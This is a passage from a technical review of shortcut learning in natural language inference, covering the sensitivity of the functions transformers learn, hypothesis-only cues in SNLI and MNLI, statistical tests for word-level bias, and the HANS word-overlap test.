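| Bag of embeddings | averages word vectors, ignoring order | −0.71 | −0.66 |
| BiLSTM | reads the text in both directions, without a pretrained encoder | −0.82 | −0.76 |
| RoBERTa | pretrained encoder, fine-tuned on the task | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The two simpler models did worse on the more sensitive tasks, while RoBERTa's performance was unrelated to sensitivity. Fifteen tasks are a small sample, though, and they differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data.

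Comparing texts within one task avoids that problem. Hahn and colleagues looked at 445 film reviews and found that the sensitive ones tend to mix praise with criticism. All three models made more mistakes on sensitive reviews, and the effect was about as strong for RoBERTa (regression coefficient −1.37) as for the bag of embeddings (−1.22) and the BiLSTM (−1.16). RoBERTa was still more accurate on these reviews than the two simpler models.

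The researchers had people label the altered versions of 60 film reviews and 30 RTE pairs to check whether RTE looked sensitive in the survey only because RoBERTa changes its answer on odd sentences. RoBERTa matched the most common human label on 72% of the RTE texts, compared with 79% for a single annotator. RTE's sensitivity was somewhat lower with human labels than with RoBERTa's, so RoBERTa's labels had inflated the estimate, but RTE remained clearly more sensitive than film reviews.

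In a further experiment, which used no model, thirty people tried to reverse the correct answer by rewriting separate parts of a text. They earned a bonus for each additional part where a rewrite reversed the answer. They found more such parts in RTE than in film reviews, even though they could edit only the premise in RTE.

### Sensitive features under a simple classifier

If fine-tuning favours low-sensitivity functions, RoBERTa's success on RTE needs explaining. Hahn and colleagues' conjecture about sensitive encoders offers an answer. In symbols, the fine-tuned model is

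f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the sensitive pretrained encoder and *g* is the low-sensitivity classifier on top. Suppose that φ, given a string of bits, already outputs a number that says whether the count of 1s is odd. Then *g* only has to copy that number. The whole function is as sensitive as a function can be, but the part that the labelled examples had to teach is trivial. Some older systems for RTE had this structure by design. They aligned the parse trees of the two sentences, which can be a very sensitive computation, and passed features of the alignment to a simple classifier.

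The conjecture fits the correlations in the table, but Hahn and colleagues did not test it by examining RoBERTa's internals. The division is also an idealisation, because fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights too.

### Transformers compared with LSTMs

BERT, RoBERTa and today's large language models are transformers. A transformer combines information from different positions through attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of vectors from the others.

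Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random binary labels. There are about a trillion such strings, so the sample almost certainly contains no two that differ by a single bit, and the trained network's sensitivity must come from the network and its training. Both architectures reached zero training error, but the transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. Sensitivity rose during training in both, which suggests that the networks learn simpler patterns first.

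Before training, the difference in sensitivity between transformers and LSTMs depends on how their weights are drawn. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, random transformers were far less sensitive than random LSTMs. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and that of the transformers was only modestly lower.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that LSTMs and transformers differ greatly in which functions they can learn. LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits, but transformers did not. When the task was the parity of only 4 of the 40 bits, with 30,000 training examples, transformers classified new strings correctly, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the training data perfectly but stayed near chance on new strings.

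One dataset combined the two problems. In each 30-bit string, the first bit determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four of them.

| | Training accuracy | New strings, parity of all bits | New strings, parity of four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | near 100% | 50% |
| Transformer | about 75% | 50% | near 100% |

The transformer learned only the less sensitive half of the problem. But Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that a low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain why transformers succeed on sparse functions. When they inserted irrelevant symbols so that the strings varied in length, the two architectures did about equally well.

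### Not a bias towards short programs

The transformer in this experiment learned the parity of four bits rather than the parity of all the bits. The four-bit rule has lower sensitivity but a longer description. A program for the parity of all the bits keeps one bit of memory and flips it at every 1, while a program for the parity of four bits must also list which four. The transformer's choice therefore does not fit the idea, often used to define simplicity, that a simpler function is one with a shorter description.

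Hahn and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that parity is maximally sensitive but needs only a two-state machine. They add that some low-sensitivity functions are not computable. For example, a function that depends only on a string's length has zero sensitivity, because flipping a bit doesn't change the length, but there may be no program that can work out which lengths give a 1.

LSTMs seem more biased towards parity than transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew ten million small LSTMs and ten million transformers at random. About 1 in 30,000 of the LSTMs computed the parity of five bits, and none of the transformers did. A function drawn at random has less than a one in two billion chance of being parity.

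### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

Hahn (2020) proved that, under two simplified models of attention, no transformer can compute parity at every input length. Part of the reason is that when attention averages over *n* positions, changing one symbol moves the result by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, which approaches zero as the input grows.

Transformers can compute highly sensitive functions with the help of layer normalisation, which divides each vector by the spread of its entries and so magnifies tiny differences when that spread is close to zero. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin show that a highly sensitive transformer needs strong magnification on many inputs, and that a small change to its weights usually destroys this solution.

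Their main theorem puts a number on this. Move all the weights of a transformer *T* by a small random step and measure the expected squared change in its output, a quantity called sharpness. If the outputs are −1 and 1, then for long inputs

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity of *T*) / n

apart from a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. The bound holds however small the step is. For parity the right-hand side is 1, so even a minute change to the weights ruins many of the answers on long enough strings. For majority, average sensitivity grows only like √n, so the bound falls towards zero. Training tends to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the weights do little harm, and sensitive functions don't have any.

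In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and copying the first bit, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose.

A second experiment is closer to the situation in which shortcuts arise. Hahn and Rofin took random functions of ten bits, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and had it label all 1,024. The completed function formed by these labels was less sensitive than the true one, and smaller training sets lowered its sensitivity further. New transformers trained on the full table of each completed function had lower sharpness than those trained on the true functions, as the theory predicts. So when the training data leave gaps, transformers tend to fill them with a less sensitive function than the one that produced the data.

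*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* argues that transformers do not favour low-sensitivity functions simply because such functions are more common. A function of many bits drawn uniformly at random has about a 63% chance of having at least one input where no single bit flip changes the output. For a transformer with random weights, the probability is 100% once the strings are long enough.

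It is less clear how far the theory applies to NLI. Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns very long inputs and functions whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length, and it describes the landscape of possible solutions without proving which one training will find. In the survey of language tasks, sensitivity levelled off with length for simple text classification but kept rising in the GLUE benchmark, which includes RTE and MRPC. Tasks that require reasoning are therefore more likely to be affected by the limit, but NLI premises and hypotheses are usually short.

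The problem also disappears if a model can output intermediate results. To extend a running parity by one bit, a transformer needs only the previous result and the next bit, so each step has low sensitivity. Transformers trained this way had low sharpness even on strings of about 300 bits.

### Choosing between two rules that both fit

Shortcuts involve a choice between rules that fit the training data equally or almost equally well. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, set up such a choice in artificial data. Each example contained one or more copies of a marker token that always matched the label, and a larger group of other tokens, most of which indicated the correct label. A network could get every training example right either by reading the marker or by taking a majority vote of the other tokens.

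The researchers varied the numbers so that a different rule was less sensitive in each dataset. The percentages below are the share of single-token replacements that changed each rule's answer.

| | Copies of the marker | Other tokens for and against the label | Marker rule | Majority rule | Rule the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 3 | 3 for, 2 against | 0% | 29% | marker |
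| Second dataset | 1 | 12 for, 5 against | 3% | 0% | majority |

Testing a network on examples with the opposite label's marker showed which rule it had learned. Accuracy fell to zero after training on the first dataset but stayed high after training on the second. The marker rule requires only one kind of token in both datasets, so a preference for sparse rules cannot explain why networks learned it only from the first.

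This is the most direct evidence that a preference for low sensitivity can produce a shortcut, though the network was a single attention layer and the data were artificial. It also complicates the account of keyword cues, because a hypothesis usually contains "not" at most once, like the marker in the second dataset, which the network did not rely on. The network favoured repeated signals, because a rule based on several redundant signals still works when any one is lost. In NLI, however, the alternative to the keyword rule is working out whether one sentence follows from another, which is probably much more sensitive than a majority vote.

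Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied a case where the bias toward low-sensitivity functions leads a network to learn the wrong function. They computed labels from clean bit strings, then flipped each bit with probability *p* before showing the strings to the network. They tested whether the network would learn the function that applies to the clean strings.

Transformers managed this for sparse parities and for majorities of an odd number of bits. On the majorities, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs once there was modest noise. But these functions are special, because the rule that generated the labels is also the best rule for predicting them from noisy strings. Usually the best rule for noisy strings is a smoothed version of the original. For a random function of many bits, its average sensitivity is about

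(n/π) × arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

With no noise, the sensitivity is 0.5n, the average for random functions. It drops to about 0.34n if a fifth of the bits are flipped. In 3,200 trials with random functions that depend on only a few bits, transformers usually came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but failed to learn the original function.

That alone doesn't show a bias, because the smoothed rule predicts the noisy data better and any good learner should choose it. So Peters and colleagues built a trap, a function whose smoothed version had almost the same accuracy on noisy strings but much lower sensitivity. Transformers converged on the smoothed version. LSTMs did not learn the original either, but because they memorised the training data. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the original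 function, though only within a narrow range of settings for the term's strength. (The paper's abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the term in the experiment has the opposite sign, which is also what the argument requires.)

The trap resembles crowdsourced NLI data, in which a shortcut can agree with the intended rule on nearly every example it applies to. A slight preference for the less sensitive rule could then outweigh a few counterexamples. But these experiments used heavy noise and artificial functions, so they don't show how strong the preference is in text.

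### Problems with average sensitivity as a measure

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) argues that average sensitivity is a poor measure of simplicity for language models. They object that it was developed for functions of bits and does not extend naturally to the real-valued vectors that networks work with, and that it does not explain how few tokens matter. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, on texts of 256 tokens, they found only 5 to 10 tokens that each accounted for at least a tenth of the total influence on the output. They say Friedgut's theorem would allow up to 1,024.

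The second objection is weaker than it looks. The tokens' influences add up to the total, so in any model at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of it. The count is therefore weak evidence about these models in particular. It is more informative that the first and last tokens had the most influence and that every token had some. The models are therefore not strictly sparse, and part of their sensitivity reflects position instead of meaning.

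Haris and colleagues propose measuring noise stability instead. They disturb all the inputs at once and check how closely the new output agrees with the old one:

Stab(f) = the average of f(X) × f(Y), where Y is a noisy copy of X

Noise stability gives tighter limits than average sensitivity on how much of a function depends on interactions among many tokens. For RoBERTa, average sensitivity implies that interactions among 15 or more tokens make up at most 19% of the function, while noise stability lowers the limit to 2%. This supports the idea that these models are simple. But both measures are limited for studying shortcuts because they combine changes that should affect the answer with changes that should not.

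### Robustness and shortcuts

Researchers have linked low sensitivity to both robustness and shortcuts. Vasudeva and colleagues found that transformers were less sensitive than convolutional networks and more accurate on corrupted images. Training the transformers to be even less sensitive made them more robust. The researchers also proved that low sensitivity limits the effect of noise on functions of bits. If each bit of an input keeps its value with probability 0.9 and is otherwise redrawn at random, a function with a maximum sensitivity of 1 changes its output at most 5% of the time, and a function with a maximum sensitivity of 3 changes its output at most 31% of the time.

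The two findings are compatible because corrupting a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label, whereas the edits in contrast sets typically change the correct answer. The network that learned the marker rule was robust and also relied on a shortcut. Replacing any one token never changed its answer, but reversing all the markers made it wrong every time.

A model that relies on a cue also gives the same output after most edits to its input, so robustness to random noise is not evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

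### Pretrained models on sentiment and on inference

The results for pretrained models also seem to conflict. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that RoBERTa was less sensitive and more accurate on film reviews than transformers and LSTMs trained from scratch. Yet RoBERTa does well on RTE, one of the most sensitive tasks in the survey.

Part of the explanation is that the two groups measured different things. Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced each word with random words from the vocabulary. Most of these replacements produce nonsense without changing whether the review is favourable, so a good model should usually ignore them. Hahn and colleagues used replacements that fit the context, which are more likely to change the correct answer, so a model can respond to these while ignoring the random ones.

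When Hahn and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of the inference task RTE with a BiLSTM instead of RoBERTa, they got about 0.5 for every input, and the BiLSTM was no more accurate than chance. RoBERTa was much more sensitive and much more accurate on the same task. Pretraining may therefore bring a model's sensitivity closer to what the task requires, lowering it for film reviews and raising it for inference.

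Transformers are less sensitive than LSTMs on bit strings, but whether this holds for language also depends on how sensitivity is measured. Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced words with random ones and found no such difference on two sets of film reviews. Vasudeva and colleagues added small amounts of noise to the word vectors and report that transformers were less sensitive on language tasks. Neither group used replacements that fit the context, the kind of change most relevant to whether a model has learned a shortcut.

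## Keyword and hypothesis-only cues in inference datasets

Hypothesis-only rules, the clearest low-sensitivity shortcuts in NLI data, work because crowd workers fell into writing habits that differ from label to label.

### How writers' habits become cues

Gururangan and colleagues identified the words most strongly associated with each label in SNLI and MNLI, and linked them to quick ways of writing a hypothesis to fit that label. The three hypotheses in the table share an SNLI premise in which a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock.

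| Label | Habit | Example | Typical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | make the premise vaguer, for instance by dropping gender or exact numbers | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | animal, instrument, outdoors, some |
| Neutral | add a purpose, a cause or a descriptive detail | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | tall, sad, favorite, because |
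| Contradiction | negate the premise, or name an activity that excludes it | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | nobody, no, never, sleeping |

The word "sleeping" in a hypothesis is a sign of contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity that a photo might show. "Cat" is another, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Word pairs can be even stronger cues. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled contradiction. Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

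Gururangan and colleagues suspect that an example in SNLI's instructions may have primed workers to adopt some of these habits. The example described two dogs running through a field. Its true caption included "animals" and "outdoors", and the caption that might be true included "to catch a stick".

When language models replaced crowd workers under the same instructions, they produced similar but stronger cues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. Mistral used the capitalised word "There" 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailed hypotheses. The same word opens the true caption in the guidelines. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, usually as a contradiction. With only the hypotheses as input, a BERT model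 correctly labelled 86% to 96% of the model-written pairs, compared with 72% for SNLI.

### What the hypothesis gives away

At about the same time as Gururangan and colleagues, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. They took InferSent, a strong NLI model of the time, and removed its access to the premise. A bidirectional LSTM reads the hypothesis, the model keeps the highest value that each feature reaches at any position, and a small classifier turns these values into a label. The table compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. (The MNLI figures are for the matched development set.)

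| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates about the participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | school science questions | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | premises with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
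| ADD-1 | premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | premises changed by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| DPR | premises with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A classifier that saw only the hypothesis beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets, and on SNLI it was twice as accurate. Gururangan and colleagues' much simpler classifier came within two points of it on both crowdsourced datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, so finding cues in the hypothesis doesn't take a sophisticated model.

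Some gains come from sources other than writers' habits. SPR has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. For these, the classifier was using knowledge about the world, which is arguably part of understanding language. In FN+ the cue was bad grammar. Automatic word replacement often produced ungrammatical hypotheses, which tended not to follow from the premise. In samples that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses correctly classified as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those correctly classified as not entailed.

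Single words contribute less to hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI than the word lists suggest. In Poliak and colleagues' counts, all 52 uses of "Nobody" and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. But none of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most indicative of contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of the data, so a word that appeared in 3.2% of them and nowhere else would add only about one point to the accuracy of always guessing another label, while the hypothesis-only classifier adds 33. Similarly, Proebsting and Poliak found that a classifier restricted to the ten most informative words barely beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI, though it exceeded 60% accuracy on every model-written dataset.

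Most of the label information in SNLI's hypotheses lies in many weak cues that a classifier has to add up, so the rule that "not" means contradiction is only a convenient illustration. A rule that adds up these cues is not sparse, because it depends on a large part of the vocabulary. It can still have low sensitivity, because when one word changes, the remaining cues usually favor the same label. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier averages features of single words and word pairs, so the limit that Hahn and colleagues proved for such classifiers applies to it. It also resembles the majority vote that Vasudeva and colleagues' small attention network learned instead of a rule based on a single marker. Low sensitivity therefore describes this shortcut better than dependence on few inputs does.

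### Biased writing as rejection sampling

*Competency Problems* gives a mathematical account of how such cues arise. Gardner and colleagues assume that no single word should predict the label in a language understanding task, because context can always change what a word contributes. "Amazing" may follow a negation or be sarcastic. If there are two equally common labels, each should therefore have a probability of 1/2 given any word.

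They model a biased writer as someone who starts with unbiased examples and throws some away:

1. The writer thinks of a text and its label, drawn from a distribution in which no word predicts the label.
2. If the text pairs a certain word with the label that seems wrong for it, the writer rejects the example with probability *r* and thinks of another.
3. Otherwise, the writer keeps the example.

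The model can be useful even if nobody writes this way. Gardner and colleagues claim only that it roughly reproduces the outcome of human bias.

Consider the examples that contain the word. Half have the favoured label, and the writer keeps them all. The other half have the disfavoured label, and the writer keeps a share 1 − *r* of those. So in the finished dataset

P(favoured label | word) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

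Suppose *r* = 0.5 and the writer thinks of 1,000 texts containing "amazing", 500 positive and 500 negative. The writer keeps all the positive texts and about 250 of the negative ones. Of the 750 texts that remain, 500 are positive, which is two-thirds, as the formula predicts. With no bias the probability is 1/2, and as *r* approaches 1 the word becomes a perfect predictor of a positive label.

The same reasoning extends to SNLI's three labels, though Gardner and colleagues do not work this case out. If writers keep every hypothesis containing a word under one label and reject those under each of the other two with probability *r*, the first label's probability given that word is 1/(3 − 2*r*). For "sleeping" to signal contradiction 88% of the time, writers would have to reject about 93% of the entailed and neutral hypotheses that contain it, and for "Nobody" they would have to reject all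 of them.

The expected share, 1/(2 − r), does not depend on the number of examples. More data from the same process tends to bring the observed share closer to this value, with a spread proportional to 1/√n for *n* occurrences of the word. More data therefore makes the cue more reliable for a learner. An ordinary test set has the same bias, so using the cue also raises the learner's test score.

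Using more writers can reduce bias in a dataset if their habits differ, since one person's bias may cancel another's. But it doesn't reduce a bias they all share, such as the kind that instructions with a memorable example are likely to create.

### A test for single words

Gardner and colleagues turn this model into a significance test. If a word has no bias, its share of a given label should be close to a baseline *p₀*, which is 1/2 for two balanced labels and 1/3 for SNLI. For an observed share *p̂* over *n* occurrences, the test statistic is

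z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

A large *z* means chance is an unlikely explanation. The test covered about 28,000 words, so some would look unusual by chance. Dividing the significance level of 0.01 by the number of words corrects for this and requires a *z* of about 4.96. Earlier studies ranked words by how strongly they predict a label and dropped the rare ones at an arbitrary cutoff. This test accounts for both strength and frequency. Solving the formula for *p̂* gives the share at which a word in SNLI fails the test.

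| Occurrences of the word | Share of one label that counts as a cue |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56.7% |
| 1,000 | 40.7% |
| 10,000 | 35.7% |
| 100,000 | 34.1% |

On this test, SNLI has far more cues than the earlier word lists suggested. The evidence is often strongest for frequent words with a slight bias, such as "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral, or "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment. "To" makes sense as a cue for neutral because it introduces the purposes added in the neutral hypotheses.

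The test can detect weaker biases in larger datasets. In the two-label case, a word with r = 0.5 needs about 220 occurrences to be significant, and a word with r = 0.05 needs about 37,000. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer cues in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole dataset, although the writers' habits were the same. A count of significant words is therefore a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. A word with a 34.1% share is also almost useless by itself, and matters only if a model combines it with many others.

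*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes a filter that uses the test to reject machine-written examples that would strengthen such cues. However, Gururangan and colleagues had already noted that filtering can introduce new cues. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses.

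### The effect of single words on fine-tuned models

Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up these slight biases by feeding single words to two fine-tuned models, ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) for SNLI and RoBERTa for RTE. They entered each word once as the entire premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the entire hypothesis with an empty premise, then averaged the probability the model gave to a label. For each label, they compared these averages between the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest.

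| Dataset | Label | Rise in the label's probability |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | entailment | 14.7 points |
| SNLI | neutral | 7.9 points |
| SNLI | contradiction | 12.5 points |
| RTE | entailment | 2.2 points |

The SNLI model had clearly learned the word biases in its training data. The effect on RTE was much smaller, probably because RTE has only about a hundredth as much data, though the two models also differ. These effects are averages over 50 words, and a 10-point shift in probability often won't change the model's answer. The inputs are also unlike anything in the training data. Gardner and colleagues chose them because swapping words in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense, but they concede that a model may treat the same words differently in context.

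### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

If no single word should predict the label, then "amazing" in a film review is as much a spurious cue as "cat" in an NLI hypothesis. Gardner and colleagues accept this. They agree that a practical review classifier should use "amazing", but argue that a test of language understanding should not reward doing so, because the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word sincerely.

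Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the two kinds of correlation differ. Suppose that reviewers tend to like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Other reviewers may well dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A model that relies on "pizza" is more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

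Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to work out when no part of a review sentence would predict its sentiment. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. Reviewers would have to praise every subject equally often and use negation in exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. They would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". If they negate only one sentence in ten, a favourable adjective goes with positive sentiment 90% of the time, and it would be unreasonable to call that a bias in the data. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so natural text will almost never satisfy them all. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

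For NLI, the premise looks more reasonable, because the label describes a relation between two texts and one word of the hypothesis should rarely settle it. But the correct label can still depend on that word. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of a premise in which a differential compounds to a hefty sum, with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Without "not", there is no contradiction. They separate two quantities:

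- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when another word that fits the context replaces the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label in question.

A director's name in a film review is seldom necessary or sufficient for the label, so a good model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient, so a good model must use it together with the rest of the text.

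The probability of necessity relies on the same kind of substitution as Hahn and colleagues' sensitivity measure. High necessity means that the correct rule, like the keyword rule, is sensitive to "not". The keyword rule is a shortcut because it is insensitive to everything else.

Finding a cue in a network's internal representations does not prove that the network has learned a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings of ten symbols, where the label depended on whether the first two symbols matched, and a "2" in the string reversed the label. The "2" remained easy to detect in the networks' internal vectors even when it did not predict the label by itself, because the networks needed it to compute the answer.

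Removing every correlation between single words and labels would not remove all shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show this with four phrases, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good".

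Balancing the pairs as well would require giving every phrase both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. For longer texts, an intermediate amount of balancing might remove the shortcuts and keep the signal, but Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone could find it. They also question whether it would be desirable, since people fill gaps in a text with default assumptions, such as that a gift makes someone happy.

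### From cues in the data to shortcuts in a model

A hypothesis-only classifier measures what the data give away. Whether a model trained on both sentences takes advantage of it is a separate question.

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MNLI test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier labeled correctly, and hard examples, which it did not. They then tested three full NLI models on both parts. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI's matched set, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%, respectively. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

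The gap is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because hard examples may also be harder for someone who reads both sentences. DIIN still scored 72.7% on the hard examples. The hypothesis-only classifier gets all of them wrong by construction, so DIIN must have worked quite differently on most of them, and presumably used the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger argue this with a thought experiment. Someone who learns a task from examples with giveaway cues must use the cues if the rest of the input is missing. Given the full input, the same person may learn to do the task properly. To test whether RoBERTa had done so, they used pairs with rewritten premises. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she is walking an ox through a green field, contradicts this. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through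 the Sahara.

RoBERTa was right on 73% of pairs overall, but on only 42% of the neutral pairs that became entailments. It got 76% to 90% right for the other five kinds of change, and did best on contradictions that became entailments, so a general difficulty with entailment can't explain the 42%. Cues in the hypothesis that wrongly suggest neutral are a better explanation, although neutral hypotheses also contain more details for the new premise to support.

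As a check, Srikanth and Rudinger tested a bag-of-words model on the same pairs, also giving it both sentences. It got 16% right, well below the 33% expected from guessing, as one would expect of a model that relies on the cues. They repeated the test on a related task, in which a model predicts whether a further sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa got about 75% of those edited examples right, and the bag-of-words model got 24%.

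These numbers do not fully support the claim in the paper's title that NLI models "can ignore context, but they don't". The same RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, but about 18 points lower when the hypothesis pointed to the wrong label. Some of that drop may be because the edited pairs are harder. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more cautiously that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, not proof that it is.

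Elazar and colleagues found more reliance on the hypothesis in MNLI, where fine-tuned models often kept their answer when a random premise replaced the original. The two results do not directly conflict, because Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI, whose captions are so alike that only 70% of the random pairs they checked were really neutral. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that hypothesis cues still affect the large prompted models of 2026.

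### When the hypothesis alone reveals nothing

A low hypothesis-only score can also mislead. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out that such a score rules out only the cues that one classifier could find in the hypothesis alone.

*SEA-NLI* (2026) presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Two language models with 27 billion parameters had F1 scores of only 21% to 29% when they saw just the hypotheses, and the paper concludes that the dataset resists simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. The low scores suggest that these models could not guess the labels from general knowledge, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion. A model has to train on a dataset's hypotheses to learn its writers' habits, and a model that mostly answers "neutral" without a premise would also get a low F1 score. Even if a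 trained classifier failed, the dataset could still contain cues that involve the premise.

Feng and colleagues constructed a dataset with such a cue. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
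| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a classifier that sees only one sentence can learn nothing from it, and Gardner and colleagues' word test would not detect the problem. A model that sees both sentences could get every label right by memorising the nine combinations of code words, without understanding either sentence. This shortcut also differs from the others in its sensitivity, because changing either code word always changes the label. Although it depends on only two words, a bias towards low sensitivity would not favour it over a rule that responds to fewer changes.

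SNLI contains milder cues of this type. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, cutting its errors by 15%. The original classifier labeled the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" an entailment, but with the word "camera" added, the label changed to contradiction. The most similar training examples explain the change, since they paired premises about children smiling at or holding cameras with hypotheses about crying. BERT with the full premise scored 88.3%, so the one noun provided about a quarter of the accuracy gained from the whole premise.

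Word overlap is also a cue that a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect, because it takes both sentences to see which words they share.

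## The lexical-overlap heuristic and the HANS test

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the standard test for reliance on word overlap. The four MNLI-trained models they tested all answered "entailment" to nearly every example. Later experiments suggest that the overlap shortcut explains part of this failure, and that chance and unfamiliar grammar explain some of the rest.

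### Three nested heuristics

HANS tests three rules, each of which predicts entailment whenever its condition holds.

| Heuristic | Predicts entailment when the hypothesis | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The judge by the actor stopped the banker. → The banker stopped the actor. |
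| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words in the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

"The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run of words in its premise, but it is not a grammatical unit because "the lawyer" belongs with "near". The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule because every grammatical unit here is an unbroken run. The subsequence rule is in turn a special case of the overlap rule because every unbroken run uses only the premise's words.

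All three rules work well on MNLI's training set. Each rule's counts in the table include the counts for the narrower rules below it.

| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A network may learn little even from the 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A network can get these right without using word order, by keeping the overlap rule and adding an exception for a missing negation.

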